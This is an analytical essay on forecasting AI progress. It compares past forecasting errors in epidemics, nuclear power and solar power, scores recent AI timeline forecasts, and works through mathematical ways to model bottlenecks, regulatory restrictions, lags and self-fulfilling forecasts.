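Leaving out people's reactions caused errors in both directions in COVID-19 models. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that many infection models, including a well-known one from Imperial College London, substantially overestimated how fast the virus would spread, even within the first four weeks. But *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, which fitted models to the first wave in 20 US locations, shows that deaths fell more slowly after the peak than the standard model predicts, probably because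 people went out again as the danger receded.

AI forecasters should not expect such a large gain from modelling reactions. In the epidemic, people's reactions were strong enough to keep pulling the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, back towards 1. As a result, a forecast that repeated the latest weekly deaths for every future week beat many of the models. AI progress has no known resting point of this kind. People could also change their habits within days, whereas new laws and chip factories take months or years. Rahmandad and colleagues add that they built their model after the fact and may have benefited from hindsight, and that their data end before vaccines and the Delta variant changed the epidemic's course.

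### Reactors and solar panels

Nuclear power offers a longer test. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 government article by Gielecki and Hewlett. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2011* gives the actual figure as 97.9 gigawatts, so the forecast was 8 to 15 times the actual capacity.

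The AEC allowed for a large slowdown, but its forecast was still too high. Capacity grew about 50% a year between 1965 and 1972, from 0.8 to 14.5 gigawatts. Even the top of the AEC's range required only 18% a year after that, and actual growth averaged 7%.

Officials then lowered their forecasts several times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory documented the cuts made in the mid-1970s, and the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published its own scenarios in 1979.

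| Forecast of US nuclear capacity in 2000 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 |
| AEC, 1974, low figure | 850 |
| The AEC's successor agency, 1975, low figure | 625 |
| GAO, 1979, assuming the Three Mile Island accident had no lasting effect | 340 |
| Actual | 97.9 |

The GAO also calculated that capacity would peak at 152 gigawatts in the early 1990s if the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished every plant that already had one. Capacity reached only about 100 gigawatts, even though the government imposed no such ban, because utilities cancelled many plants for financial reasons.

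Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. By 1994 nobody had completed a reactor ordered after 1973, and the last order dated from 1978. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so it can't explain why orders stopped. Gielecki and Hewlett point to slower growth in electricity demand, rising running costs, complex regulation, the unsolved problem of nuclear waste, and residents who would not accept a plant nearby.

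Only some of these were reactions to nuclear power. Demand for electricity slowed after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, which had nothing to do with reactors. But that slowdown was partly a balancing feedback, because expensive energy led people to use less. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) found in *What Can History Teach Us* that total US energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. The forecasters underestimated how much more efficiently the economy would use energy, and they were far too confident in their numbers.

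The nuclear forecasts show that a run of good news can mislead forecasters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collected forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The forecast made in 1962 was 40 gigawatts. As many orders came in, the forecasts rose to 95 gigawatts in 1966 and 151 in 1971. Actual capacity in 1980 was 51.8 gigawatts, so the 1962 forecast was the closest and each later one was further off.

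Anyone watching only nuclear capacity would have had no warning that orders had ended, because reactors take so long to build. Capacity rose from 22.7 gigawatts in 1973 to 99.6 in 1990, although every reactor that opened in those years had been ordered by 1973.

Official forecasts of solar power erred in the opposite direction. They long expected growth to level off, but it kept going. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, says that almost nobody foresaw how fast solar prices would fall from the late 2000s, and that long-term forecasts usually overestimate the cost of moving to clean energy. The site takes a side in that debate, but it is right about the fall in solar prices. Forecasters had underestimated a reinforcing feedback, in which cheaper panels attract more buyers and larger production makes panels cheaper still.

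Forecasters also expected the cost of nuclear power to fall, but it didn't. Factories make solar panels by the million and can improve each batch, while a reactor is a huge construction project that needs a site, a licence and years of financing. AI depends on both kinds of production. Chips are made in factories and keep getting more cost-effective, but the data centers that hold them are large construction projects. Both precedents therefore apply, and citing only one biases the forecast.

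### How AI forecasts have fared

Serious forecasts of human-level AI go back nearly forty years, and their errors have not all been in the same direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes several based on the human brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s, which now looks far more plausible than it did then.

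Ajeya Cotra's 2020 median forecast of 2050 began to look late within a few years. Tom Davidson's later model, which also allowed for AI's help with AI research, originally gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. By March 2026, Cotra thought there was about a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research without people by the end of that year. This milestone differs from the one in her 2020 report, but the two forecasts are hard to reconcile.

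None of these milestones has arrived, so a changed date shows only that a forecaster changed their mind. Short-range forecasts can be scored against what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 2025 results with the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of that year.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
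| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

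The forecasters were about right on how fast the benchmarks would rise. Their large errors were about the world's response to AI. They expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, which was the top of the annual growth range many of them used, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

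Accounting for one expected reaction made a forecast worse. Some respondents predicted low scores on Cybench because they thought companies, fearing scrutiny, would avoid publishing evidence that their models could hack, but the companies published high scores anyway.

Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so we would expect them to overestimate AI's commercial success, if anything. Their underestimate of revenue is therefore more striking than the same error from sceptics would be.

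*AI 2027* made the opposite overall error. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August they put it at roughly 70–90%. Outside forces that slow AI caused little of the early shortfall. Compute grew mostly on schedule, and OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule mainly because the scenario's starting estimate of it was too high.

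The scenario also placed reactions too early. In it, the Chinese government concentrates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors saw no sign of that. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because a survey measure they had expected to rise had not moved, although they suspected they had chosen a poor measure.

### Why the expected brakes did not show

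At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. His reason was that developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same pace, which *METR Time Horizons* also argued. About three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that he had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. By August, it was November 2027.

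He moved his date earlier for two main reasons. He cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Only the first change concerns the pace of progress. The second lowered the requirement for the milestone, and without it his date would have moved less. The slowdown may also still come, because the period he named for it runs until the end of 2027.

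A slowdown did not come in 2026, partly because developers kept finding new uses for compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in early 2026 was that no company had yet trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Someone who had foreseen that the largest training runs would stop growing might reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted a slowdown. Companies instead put their extra compute into reinforcement learning, and then into AI agents that help with research.

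Moving compute from an old use to a new one hides a constraint only until little compute remains in the old use, unless researchers find another new use. Forecasters can calculate when a given shift will run out, as Kokotajlo tried to do, but not when the next one will appear.

Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. The combined revenue in the survey grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and annualized revenue from its coding agent alone passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after the agent's release. Investors who wait for proof of returns before funding a bigger step therefore got it unusually early.

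Political responses came more slowly than the money. In 2025 hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem. Most data center moratoriums came only in 2026, and they have delayed little construction so far. The State of AI Report, which publishes and grades predictions each year, did forecast an American backlash against data centers. It graded that prediction only partly right, because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 elections. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, so this mostly correct forecast was better than the report's usual record.

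The forecasters who expected a political reaction were therefore right that it would come but wrong about when. A one-year timing error is as bad as predicting a reaction that never happens if the forecast ends in 2025 or 2026, but it hardly matters if the forecast ends in 2035.

### Which way the errors run

Over the past two years, leaving out forces that speed up AI progress has caused more forecasting error than leaving out forces that slow it. Forecasters missed the rise in revenue, the new uses of compute and the help AI began to give AI research, and most of them expected slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is the main exception, and its errors came largely from overestimating AI's help with research, not from ignoring shortages or politics.

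Even this judgement rests on uncertain measurements. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March she expected more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast and far below her revision, but METR measured it on new, harder tasks. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, and at one doubling every 3.6 months the best models would have reached about 68 hours by November. Her revision may therefore have been too high, or the new tasks may give lower numbers. The February measurement was also very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

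The record is also too short to test the slowest countervailing forces. Nearly all the scored forecasts covered 18 months or less. Shortages of chip factories and power, and the main copyright cases, work on longer timescales, so their full effect could not have shown up yet, however strong it turns out to be. In the COVID-19 study, too, forecasts that included people's reactions had an advantage mainly at longer range.

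The scored forecasts are also not independent of one another. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that a model that happened to predict the autumn 2020 peak would look good in many states at once, and that reliable comparisons need thousands of data points. Nearly all the AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 were affected by the same surprise, a speed-up that began with reasoning models and coding agents. If hundreds of forecasters underestimated it, we learn little more than if a few had. A surprise in the other direction, such as a fall in demand for AI, would also make most of the forecasts wrong together.

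A quiet period is only weak evidence about how often rare events happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relaxed forecaster thinks a major interruption to AI progress has a 5% chance of starting in any year, and a worried one thinks 25%. The relaxed forecaster would give 18 months without an interruption a 93% chance, and the worried forecaster would give it 65%. Someone who initially thought both forecasters equally likely to be right should, after 18 quiet months, lean towards the relaxed one only slightly, at 59% to 41%.

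A forecast can also cause the reaction that makes it wrong. Craig and colleagues argue that an energy forecast may fail because it warned people of a problem that they then avoided, and they count this as a success. AI forecasters who publish early dates partly to persuade governments to act may one day prove wrong for the same reason. Readers can't tell from an accuracy score alone whether a forecast failed this way or was simply mistaken.

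The end of the nuclear boom showed up in reactor orders long before it showed up in capacity, so orders may also give an earlier warning for AI. The nearest equivalent is what companies have ordered and begun to build for 2028, and the signs conflict. Customers have already reserved much of SK Hynix's memory, but the largest data centers under construction fall short of the trend.

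## How to put reactions into a forecasting model

Chip orders, permits and bans change a forecast only when someone turns them into quantities. The straight-line calculation is a convenient place to add them because it has only one moving part. Let n be the number of times the time horizon has doubled since November 2026, and g the number of doublings per year:

dn/dt = g

At 3.3 doublings a year, the 6.2 doublings from 27 hours to 2,000 take about 22 months. A forecaster can model a reaction by capping g, tying it to the scale of spending, exposing it to a chance event, or lowering it some time after progress has occurred. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

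### A ceiling set by the scarcest input

A data center needs chips, memory and power in roughly fixed proportions, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A model can express this as a minimum:

usable compute = min(chips ÷ a, memory ÷ b, power ÷ c)

where a, b and c are the amounts needed for one unit of compute. Farmers know the same idea as Liebig's law, under which the scarcest nutrient limits a crop.

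An online calculator for a Stanford course applies the law to growth rates. By default, chip production grows 45% a year, network capacity 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, so compute grows only 15%. The calculator's designers call it a teaching toy, and 15% is far too low. The world's installed AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. The result is too low partly because scarcity depends on amounts as well as growth rates. An input that grows slowly but is plentiful doesn't limit compute until the surplus runs out.

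Suppose the compute that chip factories can supply grows 2.6-fold a year. Available power can support twice today's compute, and that limit grows only 1.8-fold a year. Compute reaches the power limit when (2.6 ÷ 1.8)^t = 2, with t in years, which is after about 23 months. Compute then grows only 1.8-fold a year, and under the proportional rule in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* each doubling of the horizon would take about 60% longer. But on the straight line the horizon passes 2,000 hours in month 22, so this shortage doesn't delay that milestone.

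Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, put the minimum on the speed of improvement instead of the amount of compute:

speed of improvement ≤ Φ(I) × min(power limit, data-transfer limit, memory limit)

I is the system's capability, and Φ(I) describes how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. The formula is used to find conditions under which capability could not become infinite in a finite time. A ceiling that rules out infinite capability may still be much too high to affect a forecast for 2028.

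A strict minimum also can't represent developers' workarounds, such as moving chips from customers to research. A forecaster can instead let one input partly replace another, but then has to estimate how well the replacement works. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar number, 0.61, for how far progress on some research tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. The number has a range from 0, which is equivalent to a strict minimum, to 0.83.

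### Costs and waits that grow with scale

Shortages often raise prices before they stop anyone from buying. Jafari and colleagues write the price of compute as

price = base price × (1 + β × Q^η)

where Q is the rate at which the whole industry places orders, and β and η set how steeply the price rises. If both equal 1 and today's order rate counts as 1, an industry that doubles its budget gets only 56% more compute, because the price rises 28%. This matters more as budgets grow. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million and for the next generation at $1–10 billion.

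Waiting times need a separate term. In Jafari and colleagues' framework, orders join a backlog and suppliers deliver a fixed fraction of it each year. If they deliver half, the average wait is two years. A constant wait postpones every delivery by the same amount, so capacity still grows as fast as orders do. Growth slows only if the wait gets longer as projects get bigger.

Suppose orders grow tenfold every 2.5 years (2.5-fold a year) and each tenfold increase adds a year to the wait. Completed capacity then grows tenfold every 3.5 years, or 1.9-fold a year. If the time horizon kept pace with compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5 months, and the 22-month forecast would become 31 months. Epoch AI estimates a larger slowdown because it assumes that investors wait for each step to pay off before ordering the next.

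### A chance of restriction that rises with capability

A pause or an emergency order either happens or doesn't, so a smooth formula represents it badly. The crudest method is to assume that the restriction will happen and pick a date for it. If the growth rate halves after exactly 12 months, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in the first year and the remaining 2.9 doublings take 7.2 months each, for a total of about 33 months instead of 22.

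A hazard rate replaces the assumed date with a chance. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. To find the chance that the event has happened by some date, the forecaster adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H, and then calculates

chance = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and about an 11% chance that the event happens within the year. The chance is slightly below 12% because the hazard applies only until the event happens.

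Now suppose the yearly hazard of a restriction that halves growth is 4% times the number of doublings so far. The hazard starts at zero in November 2026 and reaches about 25% a year when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. It averages about 12% a year over the 22 months, so H is 0.23, and the probability that the restriction comes before the milestone is about 21%.

The average date slips by only 1.6 months. Halving growth doubles the time remaining, so a restriction delays the date by however much time was left when it began. The hazard rises as the horizon grows, so restrictions tend to come late. Half of those that occur begin after month 15, when at most seven months remain. The average delay is about eight months in the 21% of futures with a restriction, or 1.6 months across all futures.

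The median date doesn't move. If we order the possible futures by arrival date, the middle one is among the 79% without a restriction, which all reach the milestone in month 22. With these fixed dates, the median would move only if the restriction occurred in more than half of the futures, which would require a hazard three times as high, about 12% per doubling. In practice the pace of progress is also uncertain, so arrival dates are spread out, and a restriction could move the median slightly by pushing a few futures from just before it to just after it.

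This hazard makes a restriction more likely when progress is slower, because the world spends longer at each level of capability. On the older trend, with seven months per doubling, the same growth in capability takes 43 months, and the formula gives a 36% chance of a restriction. Leicht's argument implies that slower progress makes a restriction less likely.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hazard. It is about catastrophes, but the distinction is also useful for modeling restrictions. "State hazard" accumulates for every month that a model of a given ability exists, while "step hazard" accumulates with every gain in ability, however long the gain takes. A step hazard of 4% per doubling gives a 22% chance of a restriction over 6.2 doublings, however fast they happen. To represent Leicht's claim that faster progress provokes more resistance,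 a forecaster has to make the hazard per doubling rise with speed. Which version is right depends on what alarms people, which could be the existence of a dangerous model, each new release, or the feeling that everything is changing too quickly.

Restrictions can also end quickly, as when the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models within weeks. If the restriction in the example lasted six months instead of indefinitely, it would cause a delay of at most three months, and the average date would slip by only about two weeks. The same economist's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a reason why even an agreed pause might not last. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to catch up the longer the pause lasts. In one example, that time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring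 costs to the two countries after about 19 months.

### Reactions that arrive late

Some reactions are gradual, as when complaints, rules and reviews accumulate and each takes a little speed away. A forecaster can make the growth rate depend on how far AI had advanced some time ago:

dn/dt = g ÷ (1 + b × n(t − L))

L is the lag and b is the drag that each past doubling adds. Rahmandad and colleagues' COVID-19 model has a delayed reaction of this kind. With b at 0.1, one doubling eventually slows progress by about 9%, and six slow it by about 38%. The table shows how the lag changes the date when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

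| Lag before the reaction takes effect | Months to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 6 months | 26 |
| 12 months | 24 |
| 24 months | 22 |

With a two-year lag, the reaction is as strong as in the first row but has no effect on this milestone. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold in two years. If legislators began work on a law because a model could do 27-hour tasks and the law took effect two years later, models could by then do 2,700-hour tasks, each longer than a working year. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would grow about elevenfold in the same two years.

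Lags weaken hazards too. If officials take a year to absorb the news, so that the yearly hazard is 4% times the number of doublings that had occurred by a year earlier, the chance of a restriction before month 22 drops from 21% to about 5%. So a forecaster's estimate of the lag can matter more than their estimate of how strongly people will react. A lagged reaction still matters for later milestones, and it keeps growing for a while after progress slows because it responds to older news.

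### Models that could carry these terms

The straight line has no room for some reactions, because it doesn't represent what developers do with their compute. Gan's model does. Gan uses it to study regulation, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses it to study competition between companies. In both papers, published in November 2026, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research:

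i + x + s = 1

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

Here i, x and s are the three shares, K is total compute, and F measures capability, from 0 for an Automated Coder to 1 for AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. φ(F) is the research ability of current models. The assumptions match those of *Agreements Have a Clock*, so the journey again takes 18 months if half of all compute goes to capability research. For any other constant share x, the time T in months follows from

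2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 ÷ x)

A forecaster can use this equation to estimate the delay a reaction would cause. The table does this for several reactions, including a proposal by the AI Futures Project to reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research.

| Change | Months from Automated Coder to top-expert AI |
|---|---|
| None, with 50% of compute for capability research | 18 |
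| Customers' demand cuts the research share to 40% | 19 |
| Research share halves to 25% | 22 |
| 12-month pause in capability research at the start | 23 |
| 12-month pause beginning in month 15 | 29 |
| Reserved compute leaves 5% for capability research | 33 |

A year's pause at the start delays the finish by only about five months, because the company returns to four times as much compute and works through the early stages faster. The same pause in month 15 delays it by nearly eleven months, since only three months of work remain for the extra compute to speed up. Adding a year to the forecast date for each year of pause would therefore overstate the delay, provided that the company keeps adding chips during the pause.

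That condition is the weak point, because in Gan's model compute grows fourfold a year whatever happens and revenue from serving customers doesn't fund chip purchases.

Gan also derives a regulatory delay from a rule instead of assuming one. If a rule capped the monthly chance of a catastrophe, a company that reached the cap would have to slow down and do more safety research. In his scenario, the monthly risk from the final model without any new safety work is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. It would take 34 months if safety research were half as productive, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

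In the paper on competition, companies that have to do more safety work may respond by racing harder, which a simple brake term would miss. When every company in the model has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, companies take chips from customers and raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, the maximum that the rule allows. Safety rules could therefore speed up capability research even though they use up compute. Gan applies the model to the White House agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and finds that the agreement wouldn't slow the race.

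Jafari and colleagues' framework adds a link from profits to chips, which Gan's model lacks. In it, companies reinvest profits and borrow up to a limit, and they pay more per chip as the industry's orders grow. But the framework gives conditions and bounds, not a calibrated forecast. *GATE* is closer to a usable model because it calculates investment from economic growth and makes rapid changes in investment costly. A forecaster could add to it a hazard of restriction that rises with capability.

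### Where the numbers would come from

Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating the supply curve from published prices and quantities, by measuring the percentage rise in price when orders rise by 1%. They would estimate construction delays by comparing order backlogs with the capacity that companies later install. They would estimate financing limits from company accounts and interest rates. They warn that errors in the data make such relationships look weaker than they are, and that a sudden change in the market can make older data useless. They also recommend counting failed training runs and closed data centers, since records of successes alone would understate the friction.

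Supply curves are also hard to estimate because both supply and demand shift. When demand grows, price and quantity rise together, but when a new factory opens, price falls while quantity rises. A forecaster who can't separate these effects will get the slope wrong. The AI chip market has existed at its present scale for about four years, so there have been few changes of either kind.

Hazards are even harder to estimate, because nobody has imposed a restriction that halved AI progress since METR's trend began in 2019. Seven years without one would have a 5% chance even if the yearly hazard were 43%, so the record rules out only extreme values. A forecaster could get more events by counting smaller ones, such as the Commerce Department's letter or Anthropic's delayed training run. But none of those halved progress, so someone would have to guess how often a small restriction leads to a large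 one. Forecasters could also borrow rates from nuclear power or human cloning, but their choice of precedents may bias the estimate upward, because people tend to remember the technologies that governments did restrict.

The sample for estimating lags is tiny, although lags look easier to measure because legislatures record their dates. It contains only three American state laws, which took between 11 and 22 months. It also leaves out bills that failed, such as California's first attempt, and a failed bill should count as an infinite lag.

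The trend that these terms would modify is itself uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes METR's doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. The same 6.2 doublings would take 22 months at the low end of that interval and 33 months at the high end. This uncertainty is therefore as large as the effect of halving growth after a year.

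Gan's numbers are mostly judgements too. He takes the 18-month journey and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project. He sets the strength of competition so that companies choose the 50% research share he has assumed. The journey would take about 29 months if competition were half as strong, and about 15 months if it were twice as strong.

### Fitting a brake to taste

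With so little data to constrain the parameters, a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing them. If growth halves after 18 months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in month 27. If growth halves after 12 months, it gets there in month 33, and after six months, in month 39, early in 2030. Someone who already believes in a date in the 2030s can easily find a slowdown that produces it. An optimist can instead assume that growth doubles after 12 months, in which case the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in month 17.

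A forecaster can also do this less visibly, by choosing the shape of the curve. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted METR's data with two S-shaped curves, one for basic abilities and one for reasoning. It found that growth in the first had peaked in late 2024 and projected that growth in the second would peak soon, with capabilities levelling off afterwards. The curves fitted past data better than METR's exponential, but the paper acknowledges that they have more parameters and that the comparison isn't rigorous. Nine months later, the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The S-shape may still prove right, but METR had avoided such curves because early data are a poor guide to where they level off.

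Forecasters can partly protect themselves against this. They can choose a brake's strength and lag from evidence about chips, laws or money before calculating its effect on the date, and they can publish results for a weak and a strong version. They should search equally hard for accelerators, since leaving those out caused most of the recent errors. They can also test whether a model predicts new results better with the brake than without it. Nguyen and Fithian did something similar when they scored competing versions of METR's model on how well each predicted AI models' success on tasks. A brake that acts only in 2028 can't be tested this way yet, so a forecaster should present it as a judgement.

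### Two dates side by side

Given this uncertainty, a forecast is most useful if it gives both the conditional and unconditional dates, along with the probability that connects them. The table gives all three for the worked example. Each row uses a different yearly hazard per doubling, and in every row the restriction halves growth until the milestone arrives.

| Yearly hazard per doubling | Chance the restriction strikes first | Median (months) | Average (months) | 90% of futures have arrived by (months) |
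|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (conditional forecast) | 0% | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 4% | 21% | 22 | 24 | 30 |
| 12% | 50% | 22 | 27 | 36 |
| 20% | 69% | 27 | 29 | 38 |

A reader who thinks the forecaster has misjudged politics can choose another row without redoing the technical work. The table also shows why forecasters shouldn't publish the median alone. The median can be 22 months whether the chance of a restriction is zero or 50%, while the last column changes by 14 months. Someone planning for a late arrival, such as an investor with debts to repay, needs the last column far more than the median.

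Forecasters who lack the political knowledge to choose a hazard can still help by publishing the conditional date with a few delay scenarios. Lifland and colleagues already publish the equivalent of the first row. Adding the other rows would take little extra work and make readers less likely to mistake the first row for the whole forecast.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An unconditional forecast is difficult to make because people read it and act on it, which can change the outcome. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. He contrasts this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which has no effect on the comet's orbit. In a footnote, he calls the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents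 it from coming true.

An AI forecast with an early date may persuade investors to pay for more chips, which brings the date closer. It may also alarm voters and officials, who then push the date back. Some forecasters want this delay. In July 2026, a report that Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write recommended that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. If the plan succeeds, it will be partly because forecasts of early dates frightened people.

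Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when publishing it changes the outcome. They wrote the outcome p as a function of the published forecast P, p = R(P), and looked for a forecast that would still be correct after people reacted to it, so that P = R(P). Such a value is called a fixed point.

Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast provokes enough caution to lower that chance by 0.3 points. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 42%, so the forecast would be wrong. Publishing 42% would provoke less caution and lower the chance only to about 47%, so that forecast would be wrong too. Publishing 46% would lower the chance to about 46%, which makes 46% the correct public forecast, although the correct private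 forecast is still 60%.

A drawing by the economist Herbert Simon, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) reproduces, shows why some forecast comes true even after people react to it. The horizontal axis of a square is the published forecast, and the vertical axis is the event's chance after people react, both from 0% to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, so if it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

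The argument fails if the curve jumps. Suppose governments ban further training whenever the official forecast of an event exceeds 50%, and that the event has a 20% chance with a ban and a 60% chance without one. Any forecast above 50% triggers the ban and makes the chance 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no published forecast can be correct. A law that used an official forecast as its trigger could create this problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

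A fixed point may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. He shows that this matters less when many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. They correct their expectations after each error, and the outcome settles whether or not the forecaster knows how credible the forecast is. When nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast that people fully believe makes itself true, so the outcome depends only on the forecast's credibility.

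Investors in AI resemble the depositors, since each finds it safer to spend when others are spending. Alarmed officials are more like the drivers, because they work against the outcome they expect. A published forecast date for AI reaches both groups, and nobody has measured which responds more strongly, so it is unknown whether publishing the date speeds up or slows down AI progress.

Accuracy is also a poor goal for a forecaster with this much influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies forecasts without assuming that people respond to them smoothly, and measures their errors after people have responded. A forecaster could then score well by publishing whatever number makes the future easiest to predict, such as one that is certain to trigger a ban.

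A conditional forecast avoids part of this problem. If officials read Kokotajlo's dates and agree to a pause, the forecast's condition is no longer met, so the pause doesn't prove the dates wrong, though nobody can then check them.
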